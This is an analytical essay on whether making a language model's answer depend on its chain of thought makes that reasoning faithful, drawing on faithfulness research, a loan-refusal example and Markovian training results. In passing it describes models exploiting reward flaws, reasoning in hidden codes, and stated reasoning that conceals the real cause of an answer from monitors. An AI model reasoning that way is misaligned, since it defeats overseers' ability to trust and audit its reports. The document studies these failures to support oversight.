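# Does forcing a language model to rely on its stated reasoning make that reasoning an honest explanation?

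## What stated reasoning is, and the difference between reliance and honesty

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its answer. Some models write one because the user tells them to think step by step, others because they were trained to. The text often reads like a person's working, and people use it to check an answer, find where a mistake came in, or catch a model planning something it should not do. These uses all assume some connection between the text and the answer. Developers can force a connection by training or arranging the model so that its answer depends on what the text says. Whether that dependence also makes the text a true account of why the model gave its answer is a separate question.

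### How a model writes its way to an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. A program then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This loop produces both the reasoning and the answer, with no built-in boundary between them. The programmer Armin Ronacher calls the separation a learned convention, because training teaches the model to emit tokens that switch from scratch work to answer. A model that fails to track which part it is generating can mix the two.

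*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of stated reasoning. A user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to calculate 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

Writing down the 13 also lets the model use it as input to further steps. Nearly all leading systems are transformers, in which each forward pass sends numbers (activations) up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below it, including what that lower layer computed for earlier tokens. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can each build on the one before, however hard the question is. Activations never travel from a later layer back to an earlier one, but a written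 token carries information back because it comes out at the top of one pass and goes in at the bottom of the next. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the written text at some point, and they compare the text to working memory.

This is the best theoretical reason for expecting the text to matter, but it guarantees only that some of the information the model uses on a hard enough task must be in the text. As Korbak and colleagues concede, a human may not be able to understand that information, and the text may not hold all of the reasoning that mattered. The argument guarantees nothing on an easy task. A large model may well be able to find the perimeter of that triangle without writing anything, in which case it writes the steps only because it has a tendency to do so.

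This tendency depends on how the model is trained. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores the final answers, and the training procedure makes the token choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. In the basic form of this method, the score depends only on the answer. Training reinforces the chain of thought along with the answer that follows it, so one that misdescribes the model's reasons gets the same score as an accurate one if both lead to the right answer.

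When nobody penalises the reasoning text for looking bad, a model is less likely to learn to keep bad things out of it. Korbak and colleagues note that when models exploit flaws in their reward, the text often includes explicit statements such as "Let's hack". The researchers have less trust in the text when an ordinary model reasons only because a prompt told it to, since that text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the output. Some of this pressure can also affect reasoning models. The same parameters usually produce both the text and the answer, so training the answers to please a rater may change the text as well.

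### Through the text or around it

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call the question and everything that comes with it the prompt (P), and label the chain of thought C and the answer A. Ideally, the question would influence the answer through the chain of thought (P → C → A). But a transformer can draw on the whole preceding sequence, including the question, when it produces its answer, so the question can also influence the answer directly (P → A). In their example of this failure, someone adds a misleading hint to the question, and the answer changes to match the hint, but the chain of thought stays almost the same and never mentions it.

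An answer *relies* on the chain of thought if changing the text changes the answer. This is a causal property, so one has to test it by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Reading transcripts isn't enough, because even sensible reasoning can agree with an answer that the model took straight from the question.

An *honest explanation* is a chain of thought whose plain meaning correctly states the factors that determined the answer. Most papers call this "faithful", and many borrow Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Barez and colleagues break this standard into four conditions. They expect the text to report the causally important factors and how they fit together, but not every internal computation.

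Reliance depends on the arrow from C to A. Honesty also depends on how C got its content, and so on the arrow from P to C. That arrow remains no matter how firmly a developer blocks the direct route.

Suppose a town's licensing officer can refuse a market stall only on written grounds, and a clerk who has never seen the application makes the decision from those grounds alone. The officer receives an application from a man he quarrelled with years ago. He decides to refuse it, searches the regulations for a reason, and writes that the stall would obstruct a fire exit. The clerk then refuses the licence. This decision relies completely on the written grounds, because the clerk would have granted the licence without the line about the fire exit. The stall may really obstruct the exit. But if the officer would have overlooked that for a friend, the written grounds are still a false account of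 why the man was turned down.

The town's rule stops the officer from refusing without giving grounds, and it gives the applicant a claim he can check and dispute. But it can't prevent the quarrel from determining which grounds go into the file. To detect the quarrel's influence, an auditor would have to compare this file with those of other applicants whose stalls stood near fire exits, because editing this file and watching the clerk wouldn't reveal it.

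The officer in this story knows what he is doing, but the story would work just as well if he sincerely believed that the fire exit had settled the matter. Barez and colleagues cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions, unaware of what actually moved them. They also cite studies of patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated, in which the hemisphere that handles language made up explanations for actions that the other one had started. The people in these studies sincerely believed their inaccurate explanations.

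For language models, accuracy is the part of honesty that experiments can test. They can check whether a factor changed the answer and whether the text reports it, without first settling whether the model has anything like an intention to deceive. So "honest", applied to a chain of thought, describes how the text relates to the causes of the answer. A model can produce a dishonest chain of thought in this sense without being deceptive. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring human-like cognition from the comparison with people.

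*Monitorability* is easy to confuse with honesty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition from earlier work, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". How much the stated reasoning must reveal depends on the property. An auditor who reads the officer's file can predict the clerk's letter perfectly and still not know about the quarrel. The second paper separates monitoring for influence, which concerns why a model gave an answer, from monitoring for process, which concerns the steps it took or the topics it considered. Monitoring for influence comes close to requiring an honest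 explanation. Much other monitoring requires far less. For example, an incomplete text that mentions a planned theft is enough for a monitor meant to stop thefts.

### Where the question came from

In August 2022 AI safety researcher Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing language models through "externalized reasoning", which meant making a model think out loud and inspecting its reasoning for things its overseers would not approve of, such as deception or power-seeking. The proposal already separated testing whether the reasoning was authentic from building models that reason authentically, and both from the oversight itself. One of her suggestions for building such models was to use fewer layers, so that a model would have less room to work out an answer internally and would need its written steps more. She defined "authentic" loosely, as whatever it would take to trust that disapproved reasoning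 could not go undetected.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (July 2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them. They found that models relied heavily on their stated reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. They cautioned that reasoning written before an answer need not cause that answer, and that even when it does, it may still be unfaithful, although in fewer ways.

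Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) build on that caution in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, arguing that two kinds of faithfulness should be measured separately. "Causal" faithfulness requires the answer to depend on the text, while "explanatory" faithfulness requires the text to reflect how the model reached its answer. One reason to separate them is that reliance may be hard to secure on some tasks, and more capable models will solve more tasks without writing anything down. The more fundamental reason is that a model could depend on its text while using words differently from the way humans use them, either because their meaning has drifted or because training pressure has produced a hidden code. The answer would then depend completely on the text, but a reader would learn nothing useful from it.

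Siegel and colleagues' own experiments concern the explanatory side. They build on an earlier test that inserts a word into a question and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. In one example, the question describes a carriage "pulled by four horses" and the model must judge the statement that the horses are scrawny. Adding "joyous" before "horses" raised the model's probability of answering "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, and the model explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. This explanation passes the test because it mentions "joyous", but a model could pass every time by copying the whole question into its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between how far an inserted word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it, so explanations score well only if they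 also leave out words that made no difference.

The correction changes the results considerably. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, explanations from the largest model, Llama 2 70B, failed to mention a word that had changed the answer 24.1% of the time, the lowest rate on any of the three datasets. But the correlation was only 0.083, because the explanations repeated much of the question, including unimportant words. On e-SNLI, the dataset with the horse example, the failure rate was higher, at 29.3%, but the correlation was 0.411.

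Siegel and colleagues also varied whether the explanation came before the answer or after it, when it could not have caused the answer. On e-SNLI, the 70B model's explanations tracked the influential words better when they came after the answer than when they came before it (0.411 against 0.304). On ComVE, a test of common sense, the explanations that came first did better (0.238 against 0.172). These are older models that imitated examples in their prompts, and the tests inserted only single adjectives and adverbs, so the gaps may differ in size for current systems. Still, the results show that putting the explanation where it can influence the answer does not reliably make it more informative.

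### How much now rests on the text

Many researchers already treat the chain of thought as evidence of how a model reasons. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought reasoning, and had GPT-4o sort them by how much they rely on such reasoning as evidence. By this count, 217 papers make central claims that would fail if the text did not reflect the model's computation. Of these, 186 use the text as evidence within a method, for instance by reading it to diagnose a model's errors. The other 31 use it to support a claim about safety, oversight or fitness for deployment. The overall share did not fall over the period.

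The headline figure is probably too high. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and judged that ten of those GPT-4o had placed in the top two categories did not belong there. If that sample resembles the full set, GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in those categories, so nearly half of its positive labels were wrong. Most of the errors were papers that use chains of thought inside a method, such as for a training signal, without claiming that they explain anything. The counts for high-stakes fields are more reliable because Barez and colleagues checked those papers further by hand. They counted 14 of 35 papers in medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots and vehicles, and 3 of 13 in law and finance. These numbers are small, but they show no sign that researchers take more care where errors do more harm.

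Developers rely on a model's chain of thought to supervise AI agents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that language models now commonly review another model's actions, its chain of thought, or both. They also report that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the problem to improvements in the underlying models. As these models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down, which weakens the main theoretical reason for expecting the written reasoning to matter. Developers who want to keep monitoring the chain of thought therefore have a growing incentive to force the answer to depend on it.

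## How an answer can depend on text that misstates its reasons

Even if a developer fully succeeds in making a model's answer depend on its chain of thought, the text can still misstate the model's reasons, as the licensing officer's file did. To show how, this section compares two published lists of conditions for a faithful chain of thought, then works through a small case that meets most of them.

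### Two lists of conditions

Barez and colleagues treat a faithful explanation as a simplified but correct causal model of the computation behind an answer. They break this down into four conditions:

- *Causal relevance*: the reasoning steps make a difference. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion comes from the reasoning, and not from an ulterior motive or from something the reasoning merely justifies afterwards.
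- *Completeness*: the text discloses all the critical causes of the conclusion, so that a reader can use it to understand or predict what the model does.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the proper standards for its subject, such as logical correctness or legal constraints.

They call the four jointly necessary but also say that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly. The exception makes sense. If a model misreads an income of 52,000 as 25,000 and recommends refusing a loan for that reason, "income too low" correctly explains the recommendation even though it is false about the applicant.

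Causal dependence is harder to define. Barez and colleagues illustrate a failure of it by returning to the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and adding the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the question. A model may copy the line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. They count this as a failure because the written steps are not the fundamental reasons for the conclusion. Yet the answer may well depend on the copied step. If someone corrected the 32 in the text to 30 before the model answered, the answer would probably change too. So the condition covers both whether the text affects the answer and whether something unmentioned affects the text, but editing the text tests only the first.

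Jia and colleagues state their conditions in terms of information, which makes them easier to measure and lets them build training methods on the same idea. Information theorists measure uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. A fair coin that has landed out of sight has an entropy of one bit, and a coin lying face up on the table has none. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, the conditions are:

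- *Sufficiency*: H(A | C) is low. H stands for entropy and the vertical bar means "given", so this is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the chain of thought.
- *Completeness*: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is how much the prompt would still reveal about the answer to someone who has already read the chain of thought.
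- *Necessity*: A depends causally on C. Changing the text changes the answer, which is what reliance means.

Jia and colleagues describe these as logically independent. For example, a text can predict the answer perfectly without causing it, if the model takes its answer straight from the prompt and writes matching reasoning. The independence is not total, though. Conditional mutual information is a difference between two entropies:

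I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

The last term is the uncertainty about the answer left for someone who has both the prompt and the text. It can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed H(A | C). If the text determines the answer, H(A | C) is zero, so the text is complete in this sense.

They conclude that a faithful chain of thought "requires all three", but they do not say that all three are enough. They warn that a text can be necessary and yet omit prompt information that matters. They also describe their measurements as complementary evidence rather than complete measurements of faithfulness.

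Both lists include a condition called completeness, but they define it differently. Barez and colleagues require the text to disclose the important causes, while Jia and colleagues require that the prompt add no further information once the text is known. A text can meet the second requirement by carrying the information in any form, including one that a reader would never recognise as a disclosure.

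### A loan refusal

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, each of which gives the applicant's group (0 or 1) and income (high or low). The four combinations are equally common, so group and income are independent. The model writes "income too low" if the applicant is in group 1 and "income sufficient" if the applicant is in group 0. A separate program receives only this sentence, and refuses the loan if it is "income too low" and approves it otherwise.

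| Group | Income | What the model writes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | "income sufficient" | approve |
| 0 | low | "income sufficient" | approve |
| 1 | high | "income too low" | refuse |
| 1 | low | "income too low" | refuse |

Anyone who has read the sentence knows the decision for certain, so H(A | C) = 0. Reading the application as well gives them no more information about the decision, so I(P; A | C) = 0 − 0 = 0. Swapping one sentence for the other always reverses the decision. All three of Jia and colleagues' conditions therefore hold as strongly as possible.

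Now consider what the sentence reveals about the applicant. Write G for group and Y for income. Before reading the sentence, a reader is uncertain about the group by one bit. Afterwards the uncertainty is gone, because "income too low" only ever goes to group 1:

I(G; C) = H(G) − H(G | C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Income is different. Half of the applicants who receive either sentence have a high income, which is the same proportion as among all applicants, so the reader has learned nothing:

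I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

A sentence about income thus carries complete information about the applicant's group and none about their income. Raising an applicant's income from low to high changes neither the sentence nor the decision, but changing their group reverses both. The bank therefore refuses people because they are in group 1, while telling them that they earn too little.

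Barez and colleagues' list does better here, but only because it includes completeness. The sentence about income is causally relevant, since negating it reverses the decision. The inference is also sound even when its premise is false, because refusing a loan over a low income is ordinary lending practice. But the text is incomplete because it never discloses the applicant's group, which is the one thing that matters.

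The decision program refused the loan because it received the sentence "income too low", and a programmer debugging that program would need no other explanation. But the applicant wants to know what in her application led to the refusal, which depends on how the model chose that sentence. An explanation that is accurate about the last stage of a process can therefore be wrong about the process as a whole.

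Half of what this model writes is false, so anyone who compared its sentences with the applications would soon catch it. But a model can also hide its use of group while writing only true sentences. Suppose every applicant has a steady income and one weak point, which is equally likely to be a short job history or high debts. The model names the weak point if the applicant is in group 1 and mentions the steady income if the applicant is in group 0, and the decision program refuses whenever it receives a weak point. Every sentence is true, and the text carries, on average, half a bit of information about which weak point an applicant has. The information conditions still hold, and replacing a weak point with "steady income" still reverses the decision. Yet a group 1 applicant with high debts is refused, while a group 0 applicant with the same debts gets the loan. Checking each statement against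 the facts would never expose this, so the bank would have to compare applicants from different groups.

### What reliance leaves open

In both versions of the loan example, the problem arises before the decision program receives anything. A text that the answer relies on can also fail to be an honest explanation because it leaves out steps or affects the answer through something other than its plain meaning.

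An answer relies on the text if some change to the text would change the answer, even if the text leaves out steps. In the triangle problem, a chain of thought might say only "the third side is 13 cm", and the answer of 30 cm could depend on that line even though the addition is missing. This omission is harmless, but others are less so. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes that the third side is 16 cm and then, without comment, uses 13 in the next step. The answer may depend on the line with the 13, but a reader who followed the steps literally would not reach that answer, so the model must have made a correction that it didn't write down. They call a chain of thought "causal" if its steps measurably affect later steps and the answer, but note that it can still be unfaithful because it leaves out other important pathways.

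Forcing reliance does narrow this gap. Whatever the answering stage can't work out for itself has to be in the text in some form.

People also have to read the information in the text the same way the model does. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, imagines a chain of thought that appears to argue that the answer is A because of B, but also contains a hidden argument that the answer is A because of C. The model answers A because of the hidden argument. The answer depends only on the text, as complete reliance requires, but the reason that people can read played no part in producing it.

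Jia and colleagues' test for sufficiency gives some protection against this. They estimate H(A | C) with a separate reference model, which could not predict the answer from a text written purely in a private code. But in nostalgebraist's example, the readable argument and the hidden one lead to the same answer, so the reference model would predict it from the readable argument and the text would pass.

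Even when a model relies on its stated reasoning, an unstated cause can determine what that reasoning says, as in the loan example. Every test of reliance takes the text as given and measures its effect on the answer. Such a test can show that "income too low" caused the refusal, but not why the model wrote that.

These three gaps can occur together, and a text can also be honest when the answer doesn't depend on it. As nostalgebraist points out, a model may settle an easy question before it writes anything, and then write a correct transcript of how it did so. The same internal reasoning produces both the transcript and the answer, so changing the transcript wouldn't change the answer. Barez and colleagues' conditions would therefore exclude this text, even though its plain meaning correctly states what determined the answer. But because the answer doesn't depend on the text, nothing forces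 the text to be correct.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers have long debated the same problem in people. In the mid-twentieth century, many held that a person's reasons for acting could not cause the action. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, credits Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" with overturning that consensus. Davidson observed that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that people have many reasons for acting as they do but act on only one of them, and that only causation could distinguish that reason from the others.

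The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* has an example close to the loan case, in which a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to impose it, but the real motive may be that people in the government have invested in a low-sugar drinks business. The obesity argument would then justify the tax without explaining why the government introduced it. Similarly, a group 1 applicant who really has a low income gives the bank a respectable reason to refuse the loan, but it isn't why the bank refused. A bad reason can also be the real one. The encyclopedia discusses Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity doesn't justify the killing, but Othello would be telling the truth if he gave it as his reason.

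Davidson later found that causation was not enough either. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that they would have justified, but he never chose to let go. A reason has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

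The same difficulty arises for reliance. Reasoning can cause an answer through its content, its length, or a word that happens to work as a signal. A test that only checks whether the answer changes when the text changes will count all of these as reliance. Philosophers have not agreed on how to solve this problem for human action. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends giving up on rescuing causal theories and starting from the idea that control is what identifies an action as someone's own. Researchers who study models have one advantage over Davidson, because they can run the same loan application a hundred times with a different income, while nobody can rerun the climber's case that way.

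### When leaving something out misleads

The loan model's text leaves out the applicant's group, but every explanation leaves something out, so a useful standard can't condemn all omissions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers often confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A transformer's computation is spread over many components working at once, and turning it into a sequence of sentences requires compression. They argue that a text can therefore accurately reflect part of the model's reasoning without mentioning everything that influenced the answer. Nostalgebraist makes a similar point about people, whose decisions depend on more factors than they could list.

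Barez and colleagues accept much of this, and they grade failures by how much a reader can still learn from the text. They call the text "actively misleading" when a hint leads the model to its answer but the text gives other reasons for it, and "lossy, not false" when the model gets its answer partly by a shortcut that the text doesn't mention.

It isn't always obvious whether to call an explanation incomplete or false. In one example of a shortcut, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup of roughly what such numbers add up to. When asked how it got the sum, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That description is incomplete because it leaves out the lookup. If the model did no carrying, the description is also false, because it substitutes a different procedure for the one the model used.

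To draw the line, we need to say what an explanation should let its reader do. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation has enough detail, in practice, if an outside observer can reproduce the prediction from it. That standard is too weak here, because someone who reads "income too low" can reproduce the loan refusal without learning that group influenced it. They also find that hints can affect the answer through the text even when the text never mentions them, and they take this as evidence that the reasoning is not merely a justification made up afterwards. This is good evidence that the model relies on its reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning is honest, because in the loan example the entire influence of group passes through a sentence about income.

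A more demanding standard is whether the explanation helps a reader predict what the model would do if the input were different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard, known as counterfactual simulatability, to judge explanations of unexpected behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the actual range is 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error rate fell from 26 out of 30 responses to 1 out of 30. The models in the study ran without a chain of thought, and the explanations concern behaviour rather than internal computation, but the same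 standard can apply to stated reasoning.

"Income too low" fails this test because a reader who believes it will expect a higher income to change the decision, which it never does, and will expect the applicant's group not to matter, when the decision depends entirely on it. The triangle text leaves out the addition, but a reader will still correctly expect the perimeter to grow if one side gets longer. Omitting a factor therefore makes an explanation misleading when that factor would change what a reader should expect from the stated ones, and otherwise just makes the explanation shorter.

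This standard needs limits, because models are sensitive to many trivial changes and no explanation could list them all. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a slight rewording of the prompt. They filter out such unstable behaviour and count an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points. In the loan example, changing the group moves the refusal rate by 100 points and changing the income doesn't move it at all, so an explanation that leaves out the group fails the standard at any reasonable threshold.

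Cases with more than one adequate cause are harder. Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing anyone who is in group 1 or has a low income, and an applicant meets both descriptions. "Income too low" is now true, and low income alone would have been enough for a refusal. An auditor can correctly learn from it that the bank considers income. But if the applicant finds a better-paid job and reapplies, the bank will still refuse her because she is in group 1. Zaman and Srivastava recognise a similar ambiguity in their own results. Their method can't distinguish a model that follows several routes to an answer and writes down only one from a model that follows a single route that depends on a hint and leaves the hint out.

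Barez and colleagues also discuss whether requiring faithful explanations holds models to a higher standard than people. They defend the requirement partly because people's explanations in critical fields can be cross-examined against documents and other direct evidence, while users often accept a chain of thought without any such check. They grant that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument and rely on it when treating the patient. But the argument would also lead her to expect the model to correctly diagnose any patient who fits the textbook, and it may get the next one wrong if its training data included no similar cases.

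## Forcing reliance by removing the question before the answer

The most direct way to stop a model from taking its answer straight from the question is to delete the question before it answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train language models under this condition, and Viteri and colleagues presented a revised version of the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The word "Markovian" comes from the study of processes whose next step depends only on their current state. Here the state is the chain of thought, and the answer has to come from it alone. (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Markovian Thinker*, use the word for a different method, which makes long reasoning cheaper.)

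### How the training works

The model first reads a question and a short instruction, then writes a chain of thought of at most 50 tokens for ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 100 for GSM8K (school maths problems), or 150 for MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects). The training program then deletes the question and the instruction, gives the remaining text to the same model, and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer coming next.

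The reward for a chain of thought is

R = ln π(ans | CoT) − ln π'(ans | CoT')

In the first term, π(ans | CoT) is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer after reading only its own text. The second term uses the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model, which writes its own text (CoT') about the same question. If the probability is 80% for the trained model and 10% for the frozen copy, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1 = ln 8, or about 2.1. A reward of zero means that the two probabilities are equal, so training has not yet improved on the original model.

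For each question, the model writes a batch of texts. The program subtracts the batch's average reward from each text's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. It then makes texts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The frozen copy writes only one text per batch, so its term is the same in every reward and cancels out when the program subtracts the average. The term shows how far the model has improved but doesn't affect which texts the training favours.

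Reinforcement learning usually treats the reward as a fixed number from outside the model. Here the model that writes the text also supplies the probability of the answer, so changing its parameters changes the reward directly. Viteri and colleagues therefore add a second term to each update. The first term trains the model to write the text, and the second makes the correct answer more probable given that text. Because the second term applies to every text in the batch, it also trains the model to produce the right answer from text that barely supports it.

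The last part is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for each next token have moved from those of the frozen copy. The frozen copy was trained on ordinary language and gives strange strings a low probability, so drifting towards them increases the writer's penalty. This discourages private codes but not false statements that sound normal. "Income too low", from the loan example, is ordinary English whether or not it is the reason for a refusal.

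### What the bottleneck costs

To measure how much deleting the question lowers accuracy, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but let it see the question when it answered. Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Untrained | Trained, question visible | Trained, question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
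| GSM8K | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Average | 19.2 | 70.2 | 66.6 |

Viteri and colleagues describe the performance loss as 3 to 4 points on average. That average includes a loss of 13.2 points on MMLU, and would be only 1.2 points without it. On ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and addition, the differences are within the margin of error, so the only measurable losses are on GSM8K and MMLU.

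Some of the accuracy loss may come from the training recipe rather than the missing question. When trained without the gradient through the reward, the bottleneck model scored 62.2% on GSM8K, almost level with the model that could see the question. But the same change lowered its MMLU score to 46.6%. The length limit doesn't obviously explain the MMLU loss either, because ARC-Challenge is also multiple choice and the model managed on it with a third as many tokens.

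The gains over the untrained model are less impressive than they look. Its score of 21.4% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer. In *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the same model scored 86.2% on ARC-Challenge without training when it could see the question and a few worked examples. Since the model could already answer most of the questions, much of the rise from 36.1% to 79.9% probably came from learning to write text that works without the question.

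The method also works better on some models than on others. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, went from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but reached only 0.5% on the addition task that Llama learned almost perfectly.

### What the model learns to write

The addition task shows most clearly how training changes the text. Before training, Llama listed the numbers and guessed a total. One of its totals was 2,314, although fifteen numbers below 100 can't add up to more than 1,485. After training, it added one number at a time. For a sum beginning 1 + 47 + 35, it wrote "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and continued this way to the correct total of 761. On the same question, the frozen copy used its tokens on general advice about addition and never reached a total.

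A person can check every line of the trained model's sum. But the text also contains the sentence "The answer is 761", so once the question is gone, the model only has to copy that number. The running totals mattered because the model used each one to write the next, but it did this while it could still see the question. The bottleneck forces the answer to come from the text as a whole, but it doesn't make one line depend on another. The sentence "The answer is 761" would earn about the same reward on its own. Wang and colleagues warn that forcing the text alone to determine the answer may lead to "traces that simply reveal the answer".

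Viteri and colleagues also damaged the texts to see how much each model depended on them. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut off the beginning or end, damaging 20% to 100% of the text. On ARC-Challenge, the bottleneck model lost an average of 25.0 percentage points more accuracy than the model that could see the question. The difference was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

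Some difference is inevitable because, when the damage destroys the text, the model without the bottleneck can still read the question, while the model with it has no other information to use. The results therefore confirm that the bottleneck prevents the model from using the question directly when it answers, but they are not evidence about how the model decided what to write.

On addition, the bottleneck model lost 1.5 points less than the other model. Replacing a fifth of the characters made about half of both models' correct answers wrong, so the model that could see the question was already relying on its running totals. The bottleneck added no reliance here because the task already required the text.

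### What deleting the question guarantees

Once the question is removed, information about it can reach the answer only through the text. Jia and colleagues' completeness condition, I(P; A | C) = 0, therefore always holds. Sufficiency isn't automatic, because a vague text would still leave the answer uncertain, but the reward pushes the model towards it. If the model answers different questions differently, it must be relying on the text, since nothing else tells it which question was asked. A model that answered "B" to everything would satisfy the completeness condition without relying on its text.

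The guarantee depends on deleting the question. Wang and colleagues use a milder method called attention masking, which stops the answer tokens from attending to the question but keeps the activations the model computed while writing its reasoning. The question was still visible at that point, so the activations can carry information about it that isn't in the words, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave the options visible in multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was slightly higher with masking (86.8%) than with deletion (85.6%). Under Markovian training, the model has to read the text afresh, so only the words can carry information from the question to the answer.

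Even this strict version can't rule out the loan example, where the decision program already works behind a complete bottleneck.

Viteri and colleagues say they focus on "informativeness over full faithfulness", meaning that the text alone should be enough to produce the answer. They do so partly because judging whether a model is truthful requires some knowledge of what goes on inside it, whereas anyone can measure how much a text helps a reader predict an answer. An earlier version, *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, made the stronger claim that a model able to predict future text "must have used the CoT to understand its context". That is true when the model is predicting, because the CoT is then its only source. But the same model sees the whole question when it writes the CoT, and may have understood the question before it started writing.

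### Can the model work out the answer before it writes?

The case for expecting the reasoning to be more than informative assumes that the model can't work out the answer while reading the question, and so has to work out at least part of it in the text. Otherwise, the model may settle on an answer first and then write whatever will lead a reader to it.

In one experiment, the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes 50 tokens, and then has to predict the next 100 tokens of the article from what it wrote. Even if the model already knew the continuation, it couldn't fit it word for word into 50 tokens. But an answer such as "B" or "761" fits easily, so for question-answering tasks Viteri and colleagues argue instead that a hard problem needs more steps than the model's layers can carry out while it reads the problem.

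This is convincing for the sum of fifteen numbers, which untrained Llama almost never got right even with 150 tokens to write in, but much less so for school science. When Wang and colleagues replaced untrained Llama's chain of thought with dots on ARC-Challenge, the answer changed in only 13.6% of cases, so the model usually didn't need the text. Yet the bottleneck appears to work best on ARC-Challenge, with no measurable loss of accuracy and the largest increase in sensitivity to damage. We would expect both results from a model that works out the answer as it reads. It can easily write that answer down, and once the question is gone, it depends on what it wrote. Reliance on the text can therefore increase most on tasks where the model is least likely to have done its reasoning in the text.

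In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a simple classifier to predict the eventual yes-or-no answers of five small models from their activations at the last token before the reasoning begins. They scored the classifier by how often it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.988 to 1.000 for spotting anachronisms in statements about history, but only from 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction.

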